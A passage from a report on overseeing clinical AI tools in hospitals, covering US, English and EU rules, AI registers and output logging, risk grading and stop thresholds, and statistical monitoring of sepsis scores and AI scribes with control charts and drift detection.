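The advice on reporting is close to what VA lacked. Hospitals should treat AI errors and near misses like other patient safety events and record them in their existing incident system. Where appropriate, they should also send details to a patient safety organisation, and to FDA if the tool is a device. The examples of what to report include a large drop in performance after an update. If someone at the clinic whose scribe began leaving out allergies noticed the omissions, the clinic could therefore report them even before a patient had a reaction.

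The advice on monitoring is less convincing for AI scribes. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, but only periodic ones for tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks." A hospital that followed this wording literally could put its scribe in the second group, along with its billing software, even though the next doctor may prescribe based on the scribe's visit note.

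The guidance is voluntary. Palmieri and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the Joint Commission had not made it part of its accreditation requirements, which most hospitals have to meet to be paid by Medicare and private insurers. But Palmieri and colleagues expected the guidance to matter in court as evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the guidance. Like the guidance, it is voluntary, and organisations without Joint Commission accreditation can apply, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. Ken Grubbs, who runs accreditation at the Joint Commission, told Healthcare Dive that applicants need some kind of registry of their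 AI products and must track changes to them.

The certificate covers the organisation's processes, not the quality of any particular tool. A certified hospital could still be using a poor AI scribe, though it should be more likely to find out. In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that the New Jersey health system was the first to earn the certificate.

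The American College of Radiology has announced an accreditation programme that will examine how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

The SAFER guides are federal checklists for the safe use of health record software, and the 2025 edition extends them to AI in that software. From 2026, hospitals in Medicare's programme for electronic records must confirm each year that they have assessed themselves against all eight 2025 guides. A hospital that does not confirm this can receive lower Medicare payments. Hospitals only have to complete the assessment, so a hospital can meet the requirement even if it records that it does nothing to monitor its AI.

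### Can small hospitals afford it?

Palmieri and colleagues argue that many hospitals cannot do what the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are rural and short of money. These hospitals tend to buy tools off the shelf and trust the vendor. Checking a sepsis score on local patients takes data, statistical skill and staff time, and the hospital has to repeat the work as the tool changes. Among hospitals that use AI, only 61% had tested a tool's accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested for bias.

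They also question why thousands of hospitals should each do the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of testing every new doctor's medical knowledge itself, but no agency provides anything similar for AI.

The Joint Commission says it kept the requirements flexible. It considered prescribing who should sit on an AI committee, but dropped the idea after asking hospitals what the work would involve. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. The guidance allows hospitals to use their existing safety and quality teams, concentrate on the riskiest tools, and get monitoring from a vendor or another outside company.

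The standard's flexibility answers the complaint about committees and paperwork, because a small hospital can list its AI tools, name someone responsible for each and add an AI flag to its incident form without hiring a data scientist. It helps less with monitoring performance. A hospital that sees a handful of sepsis cases a month would struggle to tell whether a change in a tool's performance was drift or chance. It could rely on the vendor's monitoring, but the vendor has the most to lose from bad results.

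Shared testing would help more. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has proposed a network of private laboratories that would assess algorithms for many hospitals. The Biden administration favoured the idea and the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that CHAI, with so many industry members, could act as an unofficial regulator and protect the largest vendors. That is a fair concern about who should run the laboratories, but without shared testing, small hospitals have to test algorithms themselves or use them untested.

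Even good central testing would leave each hospital with some monitoring to do. For example, a laboratory's tests might establish that an AI scribe usually records allergies correctly, but they would not show that doctors at one clinic had stopped reading the scribe's drafts.

### England

England has safety standards for health software that are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and long predate the current AI tools. DCB0129 applies to makers, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy the software, such as hospitals and general practices. Both cover software used in care whether or not it is a medical device, so they apply to an AI scribe even if it is classed as a documentation tool.

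Under DCB0129, the maker lists the ways its product could harm a patient in a hazard log. It rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, reduces the risks, and explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under DCB0160, the deploying organisation does the same for its own setting, starting from the maker's documents. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the work.

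The maker of an ambient scribe might list "summary omits an allergy" in its log. The general practice would then have to consider how this could happen in its own clinics, for example when a doctor signs 20 notes at the end of the day. It might require doctors to enter allergies in a separate field.

After launch, both organisations must record and respond to safety incidents, and reassess the risks when the product changes significantly. If the scribe's maker wanted to shorten its summaries, it would have to assess what they might leave out before releasing the update. This duty was missing in the American example, where a vendor could change the scribe without anyone at the clinic knowing.

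The standards set no error rate that a tool must achieve and no fixed interval for checking its output. They carry no fines of their own. The NHS enforces them mainly through purchasing rules and contracts, so a practice that starts using an AI scribe without telling anyone may face no consequences until something goes wrong. The established versions date from 2018, before doctors were using language models, and NHS England has been reviewing them.

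Some tools also fall under British device law. NHS England advised in April 2025 that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to count as a medical device, which is a stricter position than the American one. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health.

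### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the maker of a high-risk AI system (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). An AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this approval. Systems that triage emergency patients also count as high-risk.

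The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The second date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act's direct requirements.

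If the duties take effect as written, a hospital will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that has reason to think the tool puts patients at risk must stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities without undue delay. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must inform the maker immediately and then the authorities.

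This would be a change for hospitals. Under existing EU device law, makers must report, while countries are only asked to encourage health workers to do so, although some have made it compulsory.

The EU AI Act will require makers to run a monitoring system for as long as their product is in use. They will have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and up to 10 if someone has died. Makers of medical devices will continue to report patient injuries under device law, which has similar deadlines. For these devices, the Act adds only reports of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Near misses do not count as serious incidents under the Act, so hospitals would still need their own systems to learn from them.

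Makers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies and by how much, so a public hospital may face a much smaller fine or none.

The high-risk rules will usually not cover a general-purpose chat tool or a scribe that is not a medical device. But an organisation that gives a general-purpose tool a high-risk purpose takes on the maker's duties. A hospital that set up a chat tool to decide which emergency patients to see first could become responsible for testing the system and reporting its failures. It is less clear what happens when individual doctors use the tool this way without the hospital's approval.

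### Four tools compared

The table shows how these regimes apply to the four kinds of tool. Image readers have the most binding rules and chat tools the fewest, even though doctors can use a chat tool for nearly any task. Medicare requires hospitals to track harm whichever tool was involved, but does not require anyone to identify the tool.

| Regime | Image reader | Sepsis score | Ambient scribe | General-purpose chat tool |
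|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Yes | Yes if it is a device, but hospitals use some without FDA authorisation | Usually outside | Outside |
| Section 1557 (discrimination) | Yes | Yes | Only if it supports clinical decisions | Yes, when staff use it for clinical decisions |
| ONC transparency rule, until 28 December 2026 | Only if supplied with certified record software | Yes, if supplied with certified record software | Yes, if supplied with certified record software | Usually outside |
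| M-25-21 (federal agencies only) | Yes, if high-impact | Yes, if high-impact | VA classes it as high-impact | VA does not class it as high-impact |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear: the maker may offer no safety case for clinical use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From August 2028 | From August 2028 | Usually outside, unless it is a medical device | Outside, unless given a high-risk purpose |

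## Registering tools, tracing their output and setting limits before use

To connect an injury to an AI tool, a hospital needs to have already recorded which tools it uses and what each one produced for which patient. It can't rebuild that record later if the software has deleted the tool's draft. The hospital should also agree in advance when to switch a tool off, because many staff may depend on it by the time something goes wrong.

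### The register

Joyce and colleagues recommend a central, searchable register of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, with compulsory registration so that fewer tools are used in care without the organisation's knowledge. The two invented entries below use most of the fields that Joyce and colleagues describe.

| Field | Sepsis score | General-purpose chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alert staff to possible sepsis | Draft and summarise text |
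| Users | Nurses and doctors on adult wards | All clinical staff |
| Version | Supplier's version 4.2, with the hospital's own alert limit | Supplier changes the model without notice; IT notes the date of any change it spots |
| Supplier | Maker of the hospital's record software | Maker of its office software |
| Owners | Clinical: lead doctor for sepsis. Technical: a data analyst | Clinical: deputy medical director. Technical: an IT manager |
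| Known risks | Misses some cases; unreliable when laboratory results are old | Omissions, hallucinations, uses nobody has assessed |
| Approval status | Approved for adults, not for children or maternity | Approved for letters and visit notes, not for drug doses |

The clinical owner is responsible for how staff use the tool in care, and the technical owner is responsible for how the software behaves. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign responsibility whenever an owner changes jobs, because the named owner is then out of date.

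The version field needs to include the hospital's own settings as well as the supplier's version number. At the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, a model in intensive care warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms. The model stayed the same, but someone investigating why no doctor received an alarm about a new patient would need to know about this setting.

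Understanding of known risks also changes with experience. Among patients in Bern whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could find the low score reassuring when it only reflected the lack of a recent blood test. Tests before the hospital used the model had suggested that this effect was minor.

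Most registers are internal. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that organisations publish entries for their more consequential tools, including major updates and incident summaries. With published entries, an investigator from the emergency team that gave amoxicillin to the woman with the missing allergy could have looked up whether her family doctor's clinic used a scribe.

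### Giving each tool a risk class

Joyce and colleagues recommend grading tools by how severely they could harm a patient and how likely that is, but do not set a scale. A hospital could use three levels of severity (brief discomfort, temporary injury, and death or permanent injury) and three of likelihood (less than once a year, a few times a year, and monthly or more often). A tool that could plausibly contribute to a death a few times a year would count as high risk.

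The class then determines how closely the hospital monitors the tool. Joyce and colleagues think a simple feedback button and an occasional review may be enough for lower-risk tools. A high-risk tool would need regular measurement against preset limits, and someone to examine every safety report that mentions it.

Likelihood should refer to the whole organisation, not to a single use, because an error that is rare per visit can still happen often. A scribe that omits an important allergy once in 2,000 visits would do so 100 times a year in an organisation with 200,000 annual visits.

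Suppose a hospital that uses the sepsis score treats 500 patients with sepsis a year. The score misses 100 of them, and staff spot 90 of those without its help. The other ten get antibiotics late, and any of them could die. The severity is the highest possible and the likelihood is close to monthly, so the score belongs in the high class. Some of the ten might have been treated late without the score too. But if nurses have begun to wait for the alert, staff will spot fewer than 90, and the hospital will find out only if it monitors both the score and the response to it.

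The chat tool is harder to grade because its users decide what it is for. Joyce and colleagues say that the team introducing such a tool must define its range of uses and assess safety across that range. The hospital can then grade each use. Rewording a leaflet that a nurse will check might be graded low. Drafting a visit note should be graded high, because an omitted allergy can kill. The hospital might forbid questions about drug doses.

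The difficulty is that all of these go through the same chat box. Monitoring every chat as if it were high-risk would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the hospital to give staff a separate button for visit notes, with a fixed prompt it has tested, and to read a sample of the other prompts for unapproved uses. VA could have started with the prompts in its staff's sharing app.

Grading also takes staff time. At Bryan Health, a Nebraska hospital group, five specialist groups each have their own 12-question assessment, and a central group decides which proposals need all five. When Joyce and colleagues described this in March 2026, Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after deployment.

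### Tracing what a tool produced

A register shows that a clinic uses a scribe, but not whether the scribe wrote a particular note. VA could not identify its AI-written records. The simplest remedy is to mark such records. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* calls it good practice to add a line saying that a scribe helped write the text and that a professional has reviewed it. If the scribe is not connected to the record system, staff can add a code to the entry instead. The suggested code is for "Audio Dictation", so a search for it may also return ordinary dictated notes.

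Marks that staff add by hand are easy to forget. Northern Light Health's *TeamHealth AI Consent Statement* (2025) tells emergency clinicians at several hospitals to replace the statement their scribe inserts with the health system's approved wording before signing. An automatic mark would be more reliable, especially as a searchable field that stays with the text when it is copied into another record.

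The hospital also needs a log to find out what went wrong, because a mark does not show this. Record software already logs who opened which chart, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models. They propose MedLog, a standard format in which software creates a record each time a person or another program runs a model. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and an identifying number, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the input, the model's intermediate steps, the output, what happened afterwards, and any feedback. The software starts the record when the model starts, so it logs failed runs too. The hospital can add the outcome weeks later.

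| What the hospital keeps | What an investigator can reconstruct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the record | Which notes AI helped write, and so which other patients to check | Little if automatic |
| Prompt or recording | What the user asked or the patient said | The greatest intrusion on privacy, and the most storage if it is audio |
| Output | Whether the tool or the clinician left something out | Storage, and drafts that could become evidence in a lawsuit |
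| Model version and settings | Which other patients' notes came from the same version | Little storage, but the supplier has to disclose the version |
| Clinician's edits | Whether the clinician corrected an error, missed it or added one | Sorting important edits from changes of style; staff may feel watched |

A tool's original output needs to be saved along with the prompt, because running the prompt again can produce a different answer. In a San Diego pilot, a language model answered the same questions about the same patients several times. Its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% on whether a patient had an infection. An investigator who reran the prompt after an error might get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that the tool was not at fault.

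The edits may be the most useful part. Software could compare each draft with the signed note to find many of the errors that doctors fix without reporting, without extra work for doctors. MedLog has no separate field for edits, so a hospital would have to keep both texts. Nonalgorithmic illustrates what such records can reveal with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A lack of edits can also be a warning sign, and UTHealth Houston's *Trust but Verify* tells auditors to look for doctors who sign notes without changing anything.

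The size of a full log depends on the tool. The Bern model recalculates risk every five minutes, and its pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, or about 1,050 each. A model predicting missed appointments in New York produced fewer than four records per patient. To save space, the Bern log points to values in the hospital's database instead of copying them, which works as long as nobody deletes or overwrites the originals. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, and keeping only samples or high-risk cases at other times. That is sensible for a risk score but less so for a scribe, because the one note an investigator needs will probably not be in the sample.

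Privacy is a reason to delete recordings early. NHS England says a clinic could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the note, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety. NHS England's suggested wording for patients includes a promise to delete recordings after the professional has checked the note, so a clinic that keeps them longer would have to change that wording.

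Suppliers and hospitals keep scribe data for very different lengths of time. UCSF Health, in San Francisco, permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. Heidi's customers can keep transcripts for between 1 and 90 days, according to its *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?*, while Commure's *Data Retention Policy* sets six years for audio, transcripts and notes. The woman with the penicillin allergy had her reaction seven weeks after her visit, when a 30-day limit would already have removed the only proof that she had mentioned the allergy. A 90-day limit, with a rule that any safety report stops the deletion, would have preserved the recording without keeping everyone's conversations for years.

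In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer, warns that keeping too many records creates its own legal risk in litigation. Shah, also a lawyer, would put reviewed text in the medical record, drafts under a retention policy, and system logs in separate technical files. This separation also works for investigators, as long as drafts are kept for longer than harm usually takes to appear.

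### Agreeing the limits

Joyce and colleagues want the team introducing a tool to propose a monitoring plan before approval. For the clinic's scribe, a clinician might compare 50 signed notes a month with their recordings and count missing allergies, medicines and diagnoses. The plan would also set a stop threshold at which the clinic pauses the tool, restricts it or returns to human review. For example, the clinic might turn the scribe off if two of the 50 notes omitted an allergy the patient had stated. The right threshold depends on how many errors chance alone would produce.

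IHI similarly advises hospitals to set explicit go/no-go thresholds and decide how much risk of harm they will accept. It is easier to be strict before the tool is in use. After a year with a scribe that helps them get home on time, doctors may be inclined to dismiss two allergies missing from its notes as bad luck.

A threshold for switching off a tool is of little use if the hospital can't manage without it, so the plan needs a substitute workflow. If the hospital switches off the sepsis score, nurses could return to a paper checklist at set hours, but only if the hospital still has the checklist and trains new nurses to use it. For scribes, NHS England already tells organisations to have professionals ready to write their own summaries when a patient objects. The same preparation would work if a clinic switched the scribe off for everyone.

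The plan should also cover updates. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require suppliers to highlight version changes that could affect safety, and to consider reviewing a tool again when it changes. A contract could require 30 days' notice, a description of the change and the option to return to the old version. The clinic could then run a few test consultations through the new version before using it for any patient's notes. Since the new version was going to shorten summaries, a consultation in which the patient mentions penicillin would have been an obvious test.

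Some regulated devices have a further safeguard in *predetermined change control plans*, which *From scanner to scalpel* describes. These plans let a maker specify certain future changes in advance, along with how it will test them, while the regulator keeps oversight. For most scribes and chat tools, US hospitals have to rely on the contract.

### Tools the register misses

Hospitals often get AI through software they already have. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% of hospitals using predictive models got some of them from the company that supplies their health record software. If that company adds a risk score in a routine update, the hospital may not make a purchase that would prompt its AI governance body to review the score. Joyce and colleagues suggest asking suppliers to disclose when they add AI to an existing product. Hospitals could go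 further by requiring suppliers to deliver new AI features switched off, and registering each one before anyone turns it on.

Staff also bring in tools themselves. According to Physicians Practice (2026), many practices adopted an AI scribe because one physician tried it, liked it and told a partner. A supplier that the practice may never have vetted then holds the audio, transcript and draft note. A case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a hospital that responded to a privacy breach by blocking scribes such as Otter.ai on its network and updating its privacy training. But the block covers only the hospital's network, so a doctor could still use a scribe over a phone's own connection. A health system would probably uncover more of these tools by offering an approved scribe and letting staff register what they already use without punishment.

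AHRQ advises hospitals to ask suppliers for validation data, known failure modes, hallucination rates and details of model updates, but suppliers may refuse. From 28 December, federal rules will give US hospitals less help in getting this information. A hospital that gets none can choose another supplier, or record the gap as a known risk and put the tool in a higher class. It can also rerun the same test consultations every week to look for unannounced changes, though one different note would prove little, since a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

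### How many hospitals keep a register

ONC found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. There is much less evidence on registers. The closest figure comes from a survey by the market research company Black Book, which HIT Consultant reported ahead of 2026. Only 29% of hospitals had put in place and enforced policies covering an inventory of models, their history and who signed them off, and another 48% were still drafting such policies. More than a third said they tracked data inputs and model versions incompletely, and 41% named suppliers' lack of transparency as a barrier to auditing their AI.

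These figures describe policies, so the share with a working register could be higher or lower. Joyce and colleagues write that many health systems already keep one, but they relied largely on discussions with leaders in the field, some of them from large, well-resourced systems. In a July 2025 survey of 233 health systems, 18% had a mature strategy and governance framework for AI (OR Manager, 2025), which suggests the lower estimates are more accurate.

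More hospitals seem to check AI tools before use than track them afterward. In a survey by UPMC Enterprises (2026), the investment arm of a Pittsburgh hospital group, 92% of health systems said they evaluated outside AI tools before deployment. Their methods ranged from formal testing to informal approaches, and only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for this.

A basic register can be a small project. When asked whether it had a register of AI algorithms, East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust in England replied that its existing list of computer systems highlights any that contain AI (*What AI systems the trust is using/piloting, what for and from when?*). A small hospital could start the same way, then add owners, versions and known risks for the tools most likely to hurt someone.

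## Measuring whether a tool still works safely

A stop threshold is only useful if the hospital measures the tool well enough to know when to apply it. This means comparing a sepsis score's alerts with what happened to patients, or a scribe's notes with what people said in the room. Either comparison can mislead, because a tool that prevents harm can look as if it is getting worse, and a real rise in rare errors can go unnoticed for years.

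### Measures for predictive tools

The best-known example is a sepsis score from Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to many American hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The score set off an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis.

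A true positive (TP) is a patient with sepsis whom the score flagged, a false positive (FP) is a flagged patient without sepsis, and a false negative (FN) is a patient with sepsis whom the score missed. The counts of each are enough to calculate three basic measures.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Michigan result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Share of patients with sepsis whom the score flagged | 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33% |
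| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12% |
| Alert rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all patients | Share of patients whom staff had to check | 6,971 ÷ 38,455 = 18% |

The score missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while flagging nearly a fifth of all patients. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

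Researchers often summarise a score's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician acted. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

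A tool that predicts a percentage risk also needs good calibration, meaning that its predictions match how often the event happens. If it gives 200 patients a 30% risk, about 60 of them should deteriorate. To measure calibration, analysts sort patients into groups with similar predicted risks, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |predicted risk − observed rate|

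Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Anyone checking the score's calibration has to rescale it first.

Finally, a hospital should calculate each measure separately for different groups of patients and compare the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did this for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Results were similar for men and women and across racial groups, but differed widely by age. At the study's alert limit, the model flagged 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35% in patients under 34, a sensitivity gap of 32 percentage points. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its figure is imprecise.

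The AUC would not have shown this problem, because it was higher for the young patients (0.87) than for the old ones (0.75). The score ranked young patients well, but few of them scored high enough to trigger an alert, while about a third of the patients over 69 did. A lower alert limit for younger patients might help, but a hospital would find that out only by looking at the age groups separately.

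### Epic's second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and lets hospitals tune it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

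The tool still produced many false alerts. When Wong and colleagues set the alert limit at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That limit was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's limit could miss many more cases than it expected.

Positive predictive values don't transfer between hospitals either, because they depend on how common sepsis is. The score ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University, but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis (20% versus 26%).

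The results also depend on whether the analyst evaluates the tool by hospital stay or by hour. Tuttle and colleagues first judged each stay by its highest relevant score, as most studies do, and got an AUC of 0.86 with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, since an alert three days before sepsis begins is of little help.

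Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance, because early false alerts triggered mutes that blocked later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. They tested the version Epic ships before local tuning, so muting might reduce a tuned version's performance less. A hospital that mutes alerts should still evaluate the alerts staff receive, as well as the underlying scores.

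A sepsis tool's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They counted 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through the year could mistake the effect for a change in the tool. The lowest calibration error was 0.05, or five percentage points, which is larger than the 2.9% share of patients who had sepsis under that definition.

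### Detecting drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the tool's inputs change, for example because a hospital starts admitting older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as sepsis might in a bad flu season. In concept drift, the same inputs come to predict a different outcome, as they might if a new drug made a once alarming laboratory result harmless.

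Changes in inputs are the easiest to detect, because the hospital doesn't have to wait to learn what happened to patients. It can compare this month's laboratory values with those from the period when it tested the tool. Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, does this for a model that selects chronically ill patients for nursing visits. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood tests. Clalit then reran the model with and without a correction to see how much the shift mattered. Lactate dehydrogenase had little influence on the risk scores, but the same fault in a more important input could have distorted them.

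The alert rate is just as quick to check but harder to interpret. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) notes that the new disease could have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff when resources are short. More than a quarter of patients in hospital during that first wave needed intensive care or died, so the increase in alerts may have been an appropriate response to sicker patients.

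Accuracy takes longer to measure because somebody has to establish who had the condition. It also varies from month to month. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. An alarm set at 0.69 would have gone off in some of those periods without any lasting decline. Fixed limits are still common in monitoring plans. An example plan in *SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, calls for a quarterly review, and for a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72. A team using such a limit needs to know how often the AUC would fall below it by chance alone.

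### Control charts

A control chart helps a team distinguish real changes from chance variation. The team plots a measure over time alongside a control limit and investigates when the measure crosses it. A good chart gives few false alarms and detects real changes quickly. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between these two goals.

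Suppose a health system audits 200 of its AI scribe's notes each week, and 2% of notes normally contain a major error. The expected count is 200 × 0.02 = 4. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly count varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.98. A common rule puts the limit three standard deviations above the expected count, at about 9.9, so the chart signals when ten or more notes contain a major error.

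If the scribe had not changed, a count that high would occur about once in 134 weeks. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the chance of a signal each week would be 28%, and the average wait for one would be three and a half weeks.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with the plan suggested earlier for a small clinic, which would switch off its scribe if two of 50 notes in a month omitted an allergy. If the scribe normally omits an allergy in 2% of notes, the clinic would reach that threshold in about a quarter of months even if the scribe's performance hadn't changed. It could instead read more notes when it reaches the threshold, and switch off the scribe only if those were also worse than usual. If 2% is itself unacceptable, the clinic should not use the scribe at all.

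A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting rises. Each week the team adds the new errors to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, and the total never goes below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's errors − allowance)

A CUSUM keeps a running total of each week's error count minus an allowance. With an allowance of 6, weekly counts of 7, 8, 9 and 8 give totals of 1, 3, 6 and 8. A CUSUM with a limit of 7 would therefore signal in the fourth week, even though no week reaches ten errors.

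After a signal, the team still has to find the cause. The scribe may have changed, a stricter reviewer may have joined the audit, or the clinic may have begun seeing patients who take more medicines.

### When success looks like failure

Suppose a deterioration score flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would get worse without extra treatment, so its positive predictive value is 30%. Staff respond to the alerts, and treatment prevents half of these deteriorations. The hospital then records 150 deteriorations among the 1,000 flagged patients, and the measured predictive value is 15%, even though the score flagged the same people.

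Sensitivity appears to fall as well. If the score misses another 100 patients who deteriorate, its true sensitivity is 300 out of 400, or 75%. But the hospital sees only 250 deteriorations, 150 of them flagged, so it calculates 60%.

A predictive tool's performance score can fall as staff get better at acting on its predictions. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published hospital model. Its measured AUC dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that assumed such a drop meant the tool was failing might retrain or abandon it while it was protecting patients.

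Bias can also make a sepsis tool look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues' definition counts a patient as having suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps the patient qualify as a sepsis case and makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

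A tool can harm patients without becoming less accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, these patients die even earlier, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

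The most direct remedy researchers have proposed is to hide the score for a random share of patients and measure its accuracy among them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but once staff rely on a tool, hiding its score could put those patients at risk. A hospital could instead track outcomes such as deaths from sepsis, which matter more than accuracy. However, a mild winter may also reduce deaths, and deaths may not fall if nurses ignore an accurate alert.

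Another option is to account for treatment statistically. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a CUSUM chart that does this. The chart can detect a change in calibration but doesn't measure its size. Ansari and colleagues note that it also becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the bias is greatest.

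Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that does:

corrected predictive value = measured predictive value − (tool's effect on the overall event rate ÷ alert rate)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients were among 10,000 in the hospital, an alert rate of 10%. Preventing 150 deteriorations lowered the overall deterioration rate by 1.5 percentage points, so the tool's effect is −1.5%. The corrected value is 15% + (1.5% ÷ 10%) = 30%, which is the true figure.

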